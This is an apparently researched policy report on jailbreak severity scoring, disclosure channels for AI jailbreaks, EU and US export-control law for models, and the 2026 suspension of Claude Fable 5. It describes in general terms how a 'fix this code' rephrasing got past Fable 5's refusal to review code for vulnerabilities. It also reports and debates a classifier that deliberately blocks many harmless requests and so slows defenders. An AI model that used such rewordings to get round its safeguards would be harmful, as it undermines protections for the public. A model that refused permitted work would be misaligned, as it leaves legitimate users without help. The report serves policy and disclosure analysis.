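| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 4, the top score, because it greatly speeds up experts' work on dangerous tasks |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many distinct targets, tasks or attack types it works on | High, because it works for many kinds of program |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | High, because it works on nearly every attempt |
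| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | 0, because a trusted researcher has kept it confidential |

The scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it. If the researcher posted the technique online, its discoverability score would rise to the maximum, but its CVSS base score would stay the same.

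The CJS score also depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have given attackers something new. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would give them nothing new and score CJS-0.

Measuring against existing tools keeps developers from treating every bypass as an emergency, but it has drawbacks. As widely available models improve, a jailbreak's score can fall even while attackers become more dangerous overall. The developer also has a large stake in which tools are used for comparison. When Anthropic announced the criteria, it also reported that several weaker models could find the vulnerabilities Fable 5 had found in Amazon's test, which would mean a low capability gain. Only days earlier, the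 Washington think tank CNAS (2026) had described the severity of the finding as contested. A shared scale would make such disputes easier to follow, but someone other than the developer should check the comparison.

The four criteria don't cover how many companies' models a technique affects. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a rival system used in a bounty programme, factors this into its 0 to 10 score. The number of affected models matters for the response because one developer can fix its own model while the technique still works on several others.

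The criteria also don't cover whether attackers are already using the jailbreak. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with two systems that security teams use alongside CVSS. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a vulnerability soon, and SSVC helps a team decide how urgently to act. Anthropic does consider active use in its response plans. For example, if someone were using a jailbreak to devastate power grids or banking systems, the company would begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

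In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks, in the style of CVSS. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026), it grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's criteria.

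### Where researchers can report jailbreaks

A severity scale is useful only if reports reach someone who can act on them. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared the channels that leading developers offered outside researchers.

| Developer | Reports accepted | Conditions or limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, through a bounty programme | Researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement |
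| Anthropic | The same kinds of weapons jailbreaks, through a bounty programme | Researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, through a separate programme | Open to anyone and unpaid, with no non-disclosure agreement |
| Google DeepMind | None through its vulnerability programme; users can give feedback in the product | Users can't describe the method and may get no response |
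| Meta | None through its vulnerability programme | Jailbreaks and other model content issues are out of scope |
| SpaceXAI | None through its bounty programme; researchers can email a safety address | The company may not reply |

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the SpaceXAI address. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

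Google has defended its exclusion of jailbreaks by saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's new classifier is evidence that a fix can be quick, at least for one technique. Even if a complete fix takes years, a developer can use a jailbreak report to warn others or watch for misuse.

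The non-disclosure agreements are harder to judge. A developer needs time to respond before attackers learn a technique, and publishing a prompt that produces instructions for a weapon could be dangerous even after a fix. But the agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic cover all findings indefinitely, including jailbreaks the developer has fixed. They also leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Traditional coordinated disclosure normally allows such warnings and lets researchers publish after a few months. Anthropic's cyber programme is closer to that tradition, since researchers can tell other affected companies and can publish once they agree on timing with Anthropic.

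Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose limiting confidentiality agreements to full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could then describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could inform governments and other affected developers. They also want developers to publish their grading rules and, ideally, let independent experts hear appeals. Developers now grade the reports themselves, even though a severe finding may embarrass them. They may also avoid replying for fear of lawsuits, because a written record of a known risk could help a plaintiff prove negligence.

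*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) makes a related proposal for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of AI flaw and protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a way to distribute reports to everyone affected. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports into CERT/CC's existing process. The tool is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to take part.

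Using an existing coordinator avoids building everything from scratch, but the system for handling software flaws is already under strain. At a July 2026 forum, the CVE Program (2026) heard that AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities was increasing the work of checking reports, fixing flaws and assigning identifiers. Jailbreak reports would add to it, and some would need specialists in biology or chemistry to judge whether the model's answer was dangerous.

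Developers also share information among themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement its members signed in March 2025 that covers jailbreaks and other weaknesses. This could help when a technique works on several members' models. In a May 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns against treating information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as the same thing, because they serve different purposes. When one developer warns another, for instance, the public doesn't learn how often safeguards fail.

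The public still can't see how many jailbreak reports developers receive or how quickly they act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to publish the number of jailbreaks, their severity and the time each developer takes to fix them.

### The EU's reporting duties

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which include most commercial software and connected devices, to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. A manufacturer that learns of an exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other mitigation becomes available.

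If attackers exploited a prompt injection flaw like GitLab's in a product covered by the Act, the manufacturer would have to report it. Whether the same applies to jailbreaks is less clear. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and it doesn't exclude model behaviour, so a failed safeguard could arguably qualify. But a chatbot that people use only through a website will usually fall outside the Act, because it is a service rather than a product. An installed app that depends on the developer's hosted model is more likely to be covered, since the Act includes remote processing that a product needs in order to work.

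The duty to report exploitation also depends on reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability in a system without the owner's permission. Jailbreaking a hosted model could meet this condition, because the user is breaking the provider's rules on the provider's system. But a person who jailbreaks downloaded weights on their own computer owns the system, so the developer would have no duty to report the jailbreak on that basis, even if the model then wrote an exploit for use against others.

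## How does export law classify a model?

Export controls apply to transfers, regardless of whether a product is defective or who owns the computer. A company can send a model's weights abroad, let people abroad use the model on its servers, or send them the model's answers, and US law treats each differently.

### The steps of classification

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules for dual-use items. Once an exporter has checked that the State Department's weapons rules don't apply, it works through four questions:

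1. Do the regulations cover the item? Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that they cover items in the United States, US-origin items anywhere, and some foreign-made items with enough US content or a close enough link to US technology. They leave out most published information and software, apart from some encryption software.
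2. Which entry on the Commerce Control List describes it? Each entry has a code. In 4E091, for example, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. An item that fits no entry goes into a residual class called EAR99 and can usually travel without a licence.
3. Who will receive it, and where? The answer can differ by country and nationality, and BIS also keeps lists of restricted companies.
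4. What will the recipient use it for? An exporter who knows that an item will help someone build biological weapons needs a licence even if the item fits no entry.

A company that makes fermenters can answer these questions from a data sheet and an order form, since the tank's size largely determines which list entry applies. An AI developer gets stuck at the second step because list entries describe items by measurable characteristics, and nobody can tell from a model's size or design how well it writes exploits.

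### Weights and entry 4E091

Weights are the part of a model most like an ordinary item. A developer that copies the weights from the United States to a data centre in another country has exported them, even if it owns the data centre.

In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created entry 4E091 for model weights. The entry covered closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained using at least 10^26 computing operations.

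BIS used training compute as a stand-in for capability. Developers can count training operations without testing the model, but the count doesn't show what the model has learned. Two models whose exploit-writing abilities differ as much as those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview could fall under the export-control entry on the same terms.

Under BIS (2025), the rule also applied to weights that a company produced abroad with controlled US chips, including weights it had only fine-tuned there. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could take controlled weights to most destinations without a licence if they met security standards. To meet these standards, they had to keep the weights on dedicated devices, vet staff, and limit how fast data could leave through any interface to prevent anyone from copying the weights out.

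The rule's guidelines for approved data centres still let operators give customers access to a controlled model through a programming interface, and they did not apply to developers that deliberately published their model's weights. People abroad could therefore obtain a dangerous capability by either route.

Entry 4E091 stayed in the regulations for 22 months, but BIS never enforced it.

| Date | Event | Status of 4E091 |
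|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule takes effect | In force, with compliance due from 15 May |
| 13 May 2025 | Commerce announces that it will not enforce the rule | In force but unenforced |
| 26 February 2026 | BIS sends the White House a final rule on its AI plans for review | In force but unenforced |
| 13 March 2026 | The White House announces that BIS has withdrawn that final rule | In force but unenforced |
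| 12 May 2026 | Congress's audit office confirms that the AI Diffusion Rule is still in effect | In force but unenforced |
| 19 November 2026 | A new BIS rule removes the entry | Gone |

GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the entry's legal force had not changed, and that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. Some accounts treat the entry as gone from May 2025 because Commerce's press release had the word "rescission" in its title, but Commerce later told GAO that it had only begun the process. The withdrawn final rule could have settled the matter sooner. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) links it to an earlier plan to rescind parts of the AI Diffusion Rule. In the meantime, companies had to make what Pillsbury, a law firm, called "risk-based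 decisions" about compliance.

Published weights generally aren't subject to the regulations, but closed weights held in the United States still are. A developer may need a licence to send closed weights to a restricted company, and can't knowingly send them to a biological weapons programme without one. But unless another entry fits, the weights of a model that writes exploits now belong in EAR99.

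Under a 2016 rule that Latham & Watkins describe, storing controlled technology on many foreign servers does not count as an export if the company uses end-to-end encryption and gives no foreign person the means of access. The rule helps with backups, but a server has to decrypt a model's weights to run it.

### Hosted access and the cloud opinions

BIS's main guidance on hosted services comes from three advisory opinions on cloud computing, all much older than today's models.

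BIS (2009) answered a question from a company that rented out computing power. Because the company shipped no goods, software or technology to its customers, BIS decided that the service was not subject to export regulations and that the company didn't have to ask about customers' nationality. If a customer used the machines to produce controlled data and then exported it, the company was not the exporter.

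In 2011, BIS applied the same reasoning to cloud providers' staff. A provider did not need deemed export licences for foreign technicians who could see customers' controlled data, because it was not the exporter of that data. Nixon Peabody (2011), another law firm, observed that the opinions covered few situations and put the burden of compliance on customers.

BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) covers the case closest to an AI service, software that customers use on a server without downloading it. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gives the example of a foreign user running Photoshop on a US server, much as if it were installed on their own computer. BIS found no export of software, because the user only sends data and receives the processed result. But it added that "there may be export of technology in this context".

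On this reasoning, a foreign user can repeatedly ask a hosted model to find vulnerabilities without the provider exporting the model. The opinions give weaker support for applying the same reasoning to the rest of the service. The company in the 2009 case told BIS that it could not see what its customers were running, and BIS warned that different facts might lead to different duties. An AI provider, by contrast, runs its own model, can screen requests, and sends users the model's answers.

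The 2009 opinion also left one restriction on services in place. A US provider needed a licence if it knew its service would directly assist certain missile work or the development of chemical or biological weapons. "Knowledge" includes awareness that such assistance is highly probable, so a provider that monitors requests for misuse is much more likely to have it than one that only rents out machines.

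### The Remote Access Security Act and the November 2026 rule

Congress and BIS have since turned to remote access, mainly because Chinese companies could still rent the most advanced AI chips in other countries after BIS began restricting exports of those chips to China in 2022.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licences when foreign persons use a controlled item over a network, if the Commerce Department finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Its sponsors wanted to restrict rented chips, but the text refers to any item under US export jurisdiction, so BIS could probably apply it to hosted models too. BIS would first have to write rules on which items and users need a licence.

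The Senate's version refers directly to capabilities by including remote access for training AI models that can help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction or carry out offensive cyber operations. That would cover a customer who rents chips to train such a model, but the wording is not aimed at a customer who uses a finished one.

In March 2026 the bill was waiting in the Senate Banking Committee. It lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. A narrower proposal, the Cloud Security Act, followed in June. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

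BIS's November 2026 rule relies on the agency's existing power over chips. The rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main test. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

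"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips provide that much. Linked data centres count together, and a data centre that already provides this much must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue.

The rule would cover a Chinese company that rents a large cluster in Malaysia to train a model, but not a criminal in Europe who uses a hosted model to write exploits, because the test depends on the amount of computing power and where the customer is headquartered, not on what the model can do. A provider serving many Chinese companies from an overseas data centre might have to count their use, but one ordinary user would fall far below the threshold. The new test also appears not to cover chips that stay in the United States, because nobody exports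 them.

The law firm Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the rule narrows BIS's older position on cloud computing without overturning it. Under that position, remote use of software was not an export as long as users received no code or controlled technology, but a model that writes software routinely sends its users code.

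### Are a model's answers exports?

Just Security argues that a model's outputs can be export-controlled. Both the Commerce and State Department rules define controlled information by its content, so a detailed design for a missile guidance system is controlled even if a model produced it.

The Law Reform Institute, whose staff wrote the article, tested whether public models produce such information. It worked with an expert who had helped the State Department decide which items its weapons rules cover. They questioned models from four leading US developers about several categories of weapons and military equipment. Every model responded to questions in at least one category with information that would probably need a licence.

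The testers used plain questions and no jailbreaks, so a determined user might get more. But nobody built anything from the answers to see whether they were right, and the institute keeps the categories secret for security reasons, which makes the result hard for outsiders to check. The tests support the claim that controlled outputs already exist, but don't show how common or useful those outputs are.

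If a model gives controlled information to a user in China, someone must count as the exporter. The regulations define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to decide on and control sending the item. According to Just Security, the developer is the best candidate when it also runs the service, because it chooses the safeguards and decides who gets access. Civil liability is strict, so a developer could be liable even if the user jailbroke the model.

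A developer could cite the 2009 opinion in response. In it, BIS reasoned that a customer outside the United States can't be the exporter, even though it gets the main benefit from exporting the results, and that the provider isn't the exporter either. Applied to a chatbot, this reasoning would leave nobody responsible. But the comparison is weak because the 2009 customer supplied the program and the data, while an AI provider supplies the model that writes the answer. Neither department has issued authoritative guidance.

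The developer can also argue that the information was already public, since models learn largely from public text. This defence works for an answer that repeats a textbook, but it may fail if the model combines scattered facts into a working design that nobody has published. The State Department's exclusion for public information is also narrower than Commerce's, and covers only information released through certain channels, such as bookstores, public libraries and some university research. A new answer does not become public just because a public chatbot produced it, since it goes to one user.

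Even a careful developer would struggle to apply these rules while a user waits for an answer. An expert may need hours to classify one document, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can lie about. Blocking every subject on the control lists would cut off much legitimate engineering and science. Just Security therefore recommends that the government focus on the most sensitive fields and consider whether foreign models offer the same help.

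### Safety testing and technology control plans

The same rules apply inside AI companies. Employees may use models that are more capable than the public versions and have fewer safeguards. If a foreign employee in California gets controlled information from such a model, the company may have made a deemed export.

Universities and defence contractors manage this risk with technology control plans, which set out who may see controlled information and how the organisation will protect it. Just Security suggests that AI companies adopt these plans, with logs of internal model use, staff screening, training and regular audits.

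Testing for biological risk makes the problem harder because the testers are trying to produce dangerous information. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, note that many leading specialists are foreign nationals. Commerce controls unpublished information on producing the Nipah virus, the 1918 influenza virus or the poison ricin. The prompts, the model's answers and the final report could all contain it, so one evaluation might involve several exports to different foreign colleagues.

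The Commerce Department's rules are fairly flexible. They let exporters share information on certain biological technologies without a licence with nationals of countries in the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological weapons materials. The State Department's rules, which cover agents designed or modified for military use, require authorisation for almost any foreign recipient. Even the exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia exclude these agents.

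Either department can take a month or more to approve a first application, but AI companies often want to finish testing within weeks. Companies can delay the release, use only American testers, or risk breaking the law. Multiyear approvals for named people would help with regular partners, but not when a company needs a new specialist quickly.

The Commerce rules also restrict services that a US person knows "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think good-faith testing should not count as such a service, but they want BIS to confirm this.

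In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for general permission to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without individual licences. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a narrower exemption for approved organisations, conditional on staff screening, record-keeping and audits. They also see a benefit in the present rules, because a company has a good reason to find out what its model can do before release if it may be liable when the public model gives foreigners controlled information.

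### Do the intrusion-software controls cover a model that writes exploits?

In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which just over 40 countries coordinate their export control lists, added controls specifically for hacking tools amid concern about sales of spyware to repressive governments. These controls define "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and then to extract or change data or make a program run instructions supplied from outside.

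The controls cover systems and software specially designed or modified to generate, control or deliver intrusion software, and technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. Security researchers objected that the controls could stop them from sharing information about flaws across borders, and members later exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response from the technology controls. The United States put its version into effect in 2022.

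A model that writes working exploits can generate intrusion software, but it is less clear that anyone "specially designed" it for that purpose. Under the US definition, an item is specially designed if its development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for the controlled function, with an exception for software developed for general use. Anthropic has a strong argument that the controls don't apply to Mythos Preview, because it did not explicitly train the model to write exploits.

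That argument would be weaker for a model fine-tuned to write exploits, or for an attack program built around a general model. The controls can therefore cover a purpose-built hacking product but not the general-purpose model that provides most of its capability.

A model's explanation of how to develop an exploit could count as controlled technology, even though the finished exploit may fall outside these controls because it is intrusion software rather than a tool for making it. The exemption for vulnerability disclosure may apply if the user is reporting the flaw to the affected company.

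### The EU's dual-use regulation

The EU's dual-use regulation of 2021 follows similar steps, but national authorities decide most licence applications. Its list includes the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software, so the same question about special design applies to a general-purpose model. The EU did not add a matching entry for model weights when the United States adopted 4E091.

Under the regulation, making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU counts as an export. This is clearly relevant to downloads of unpublished weights, but it is less certain that someone who only uses a model on a European server has received the software.

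The EU has no general deemed export rule, so a French AI company can usually share test results with a Canadian employee in Paris without exporting them. Narrower limits apply to technical assistance connected with weapons and certain military uses.

The EU can also restrict exports of unlisted cyber-surveillance products. An exporter needs authorisation if the authorities have warned it that a product may be intended for internal repression or serious human rights violations, and it must notify them if it learns of such a use itself. But the control covers only products specially designed for covert surveillance of people, and a general-purpose model would rarely qualify.

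## What happened when export law was applied to a released model?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two AI models that customers were already using, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days, before any court had decided whether they were legal.

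### Release, shutdown and return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Only safeguards keep Fable 5's users from the hacking ability available in Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private organisations and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak.

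Within three days, researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of the safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and competes with it. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, relayed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the government acted after a 24-hour scramble.

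At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses such letters to require one company to get a licence for a specified transaction, effective immediately and without public consultation. BIS had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*, Anthropic needed a licence to send either model out of the United States, move it between or within other countries, or release it to a foreign person in the United States. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order covered some of Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by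 News Times (2026).

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. It switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Its older models stayed available.

On 26 June, Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" have Mythos 5 again. Under the terms quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, Anthropic no longer needed a licence for organisations listed in an annex, for their foreign employees or for its own. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

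Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. This order is strange if the worry was a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, but it makes sense for export licensing, which works best when the government knows who the recipients are. Officials could list the organisations using Mythos 5, but not the members of the public using Fable 5.

### What Amazon's researchers found

The most detailed public account of the Amazon research comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and helped renegotiate the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software. Anthropic shared the paper with her privately and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she appears to be the only outside expert to have read the Amazon paper.

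The researchers collected open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and added new code with planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. When they instead asked the models to "fix this code", they got answers that they could manually turn, in several steps, into scripts for testing the patches.

Anthropic adds that in one case Fable 5 produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. That may not contradict Moussouris's description, because one way to test a security patch is to try the attack it is meant to stop.

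Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older model, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that distinguish Mythos 5 from other models.

This is good evidence that the particular answers in Amazon's paper gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about the technique. The researchers used known and planted flaws, many of them apparently simple, so weaker models could do as well. To learn whether "fix this code" would also release Fable 5's stronger abilities, someone would have to try it on important software with undiscovered flaws. Anthropic is also a party to the dispute. It chose the models for comparison while its main product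 was off the market, and few outsiders could check the results without the paper.

Moussouris and Anthropic disagree about whether the researchers bypassed anything. She calls their requests ordinary defensive work, since defenders repeatedly find flaws, fix them and test the fixes. Anthropic considers the finding a minor jailbreak. It had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests so that dangerous ones would be less likely to get through. It calls this extra blocking a safety margin, and it believes the Amazon technique got past some of it without getting dangerous requests through.

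Even so, Anthropic trained its new classifier to block the technique. Blocked requests now go to Opus 4.8, so a programmer who wants help with an ordinary bug may get a less capable model. Moussouris had warned that any fix would weaken Fable 5 for defenders, and she argues in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this has happened. She points out that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so they can't avoid the filter by switching models. Her concern is plausible, but the size of the problem is hard to judge because Anthropic gave a figure for the attacks the classifier blocks and none for the additional harmless requests.

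### The government's case

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council and formerly the administration's AI czar, gave the government's account on 13 June. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of the guardrails separating the consumer model from the unrestricted one. According to Tom's Hardware's report of his account, the government warned Anthropic, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks said the administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic patched the jailbreak.

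Sacks described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. The next day, a senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

There is a serious argument for the suspension. Anthropic itself rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human security experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If a few ordinary words could get past the safeguards on the public version, officials had reason to fear that other phrases would get further. They couldn't have determined the extent of the weakness over a weekend, and attackers could have exploited it in the meantime. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds this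 argument persuasive, on the grounds that a cautious government stops the transfer first and settles the technical merits later.

Much of Sacks's case depends on whether Anthropic refused to act, and the company denies his account. Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that Anthropic also complained of receiving a 90-minute ultimatum and no genuine request to cooperate. Neither side has produced a record of the conversations that would settle the dispute.

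Anthropic also objected to the standard, arguing that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases because every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to them. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in statute.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the controls. Their letter shows how much defenders valued the models. But according to Moussouris, the signers had not read the Amazon paper, so the letter can't show that the finding was harmless.

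Some later evidence is awkward for the government. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When asked who did the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body for AI models, according to S&P Global (2026). But Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a serious gap, but if the government found one, it has not described it publicly.

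The government and Anthropic were already in conflict. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it sought limits on military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein also notes reports that officials had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. This makes it reasonable to suspect retaliation, but it doesn't prove the security concern was a pretext.

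### The authorities in the letter

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, 50 USC 4817(b)(1), lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

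Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, acknowledges that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But it finds no precedent for requiring licences for every foreign person worldwide on that basis. Anthropic would have needed a licence even to serve a nurse in Canada, who is not a plausible route to Russian military intelligence.

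Both provisions also depend on there being an export or transfer. Rozenshtein separates three things that Commerce might have been trying to control.

| Possible target | How well export law fits | Who would lose access |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Well, because they are technology that someone can copy | Foreign employees who handle the weights, but not ordinary users |
| Dangerous answers | Arguably, because an answer can contain controlled information | Foreign users who would receive such answers |
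| Any use of the hosted model | Poorly, because users do not receive the model | All foreign users |

Anthropic understood the order to cover all foreign use. On that reading, Commerce would have to show that letting a foreign person inside the United States use Fable 5 "releases" technology to that person.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the fullest case that access to the model is not an export. Users of Fable 5 never see its weights, design or source code. In a 2016 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. The agency's older opinions on cloud computing, still on its website, support this view. So does the Remote Access Security Act, since Congress would have less reason to extend BIS's powers to remote use if they already covered it.

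Commerce could answer that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the export regulations exclude object code, the form of software that computers run, from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. By analogy, the possibility of distillation doesn't turn every conversation into a release. The analogy would be less helpful to someone who was actually distilling the model.

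Commerce might do better by arguing that some of the models' answers are controlled technology, since users plainly receive the answers. But Lutnick named the models as the controlled items, not a class of answers, and he did not identify any controlled product that the answers would help someone make.

Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could use the exemption for widely distributed software. But the company's best argument is that users never receive the software, and if so, it is hard to maintain that Anthropic has distributed it widely.

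Entry 4E091, the unenforced control on model weights, would have helped Commerce little, because Anthropic was not sending the weights to its customers.

### The lawsuit and the questions from Congress

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech sued the government in federal court in Washington. The US company had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement.

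Legion argued that no statute gave Commerce this power. It invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance. It also argued that emergency-powers law, another possible basis for the order, excludes "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

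Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which gave Legion much of what it wanted and may have made the case moot, though Legion could respond that Commerce has kept the option of reimposing them. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a ruling or a dismissal, so the case has not settled whether hosted access is an export.

Congress has not received a clear answer either. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick 12 questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind the order, and asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and what it had to do to get the controls lifted. They requested a response by 26 June, but no reply appears to be public.

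They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that they believe the emerging-technology statute requires. At the July hearing, Kessler said there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but these letters do not need their formal approval. Kessler explained how BIS normally uses the letters but did not address the separate process in the statute that Lutnick had cited.

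### Licensing recipients when the problem is a safeguard

The government wanted to know whether Fable 5's safeguards were good enough, and export licensing gave it no direct way to find out. Read literally, the order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while cutting off a hospital's security team in Japan.

Rozenshtein warned that the controls might also bar some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem, because they were not US citizens or permanent residents. Lutnick's second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5.

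Anthropic and the government resolved the dispute through work that is not part of export classification. They reviewed Amazon's evidence, Anthropic trained a new classifier, and CAISI tested it. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three general commitments in Lutnick's letter of 30 June: Anthropic would proactively look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for model releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He gave no criteria for doing so, and another developer could not tell from the letter how strong its own safeguards had to be.

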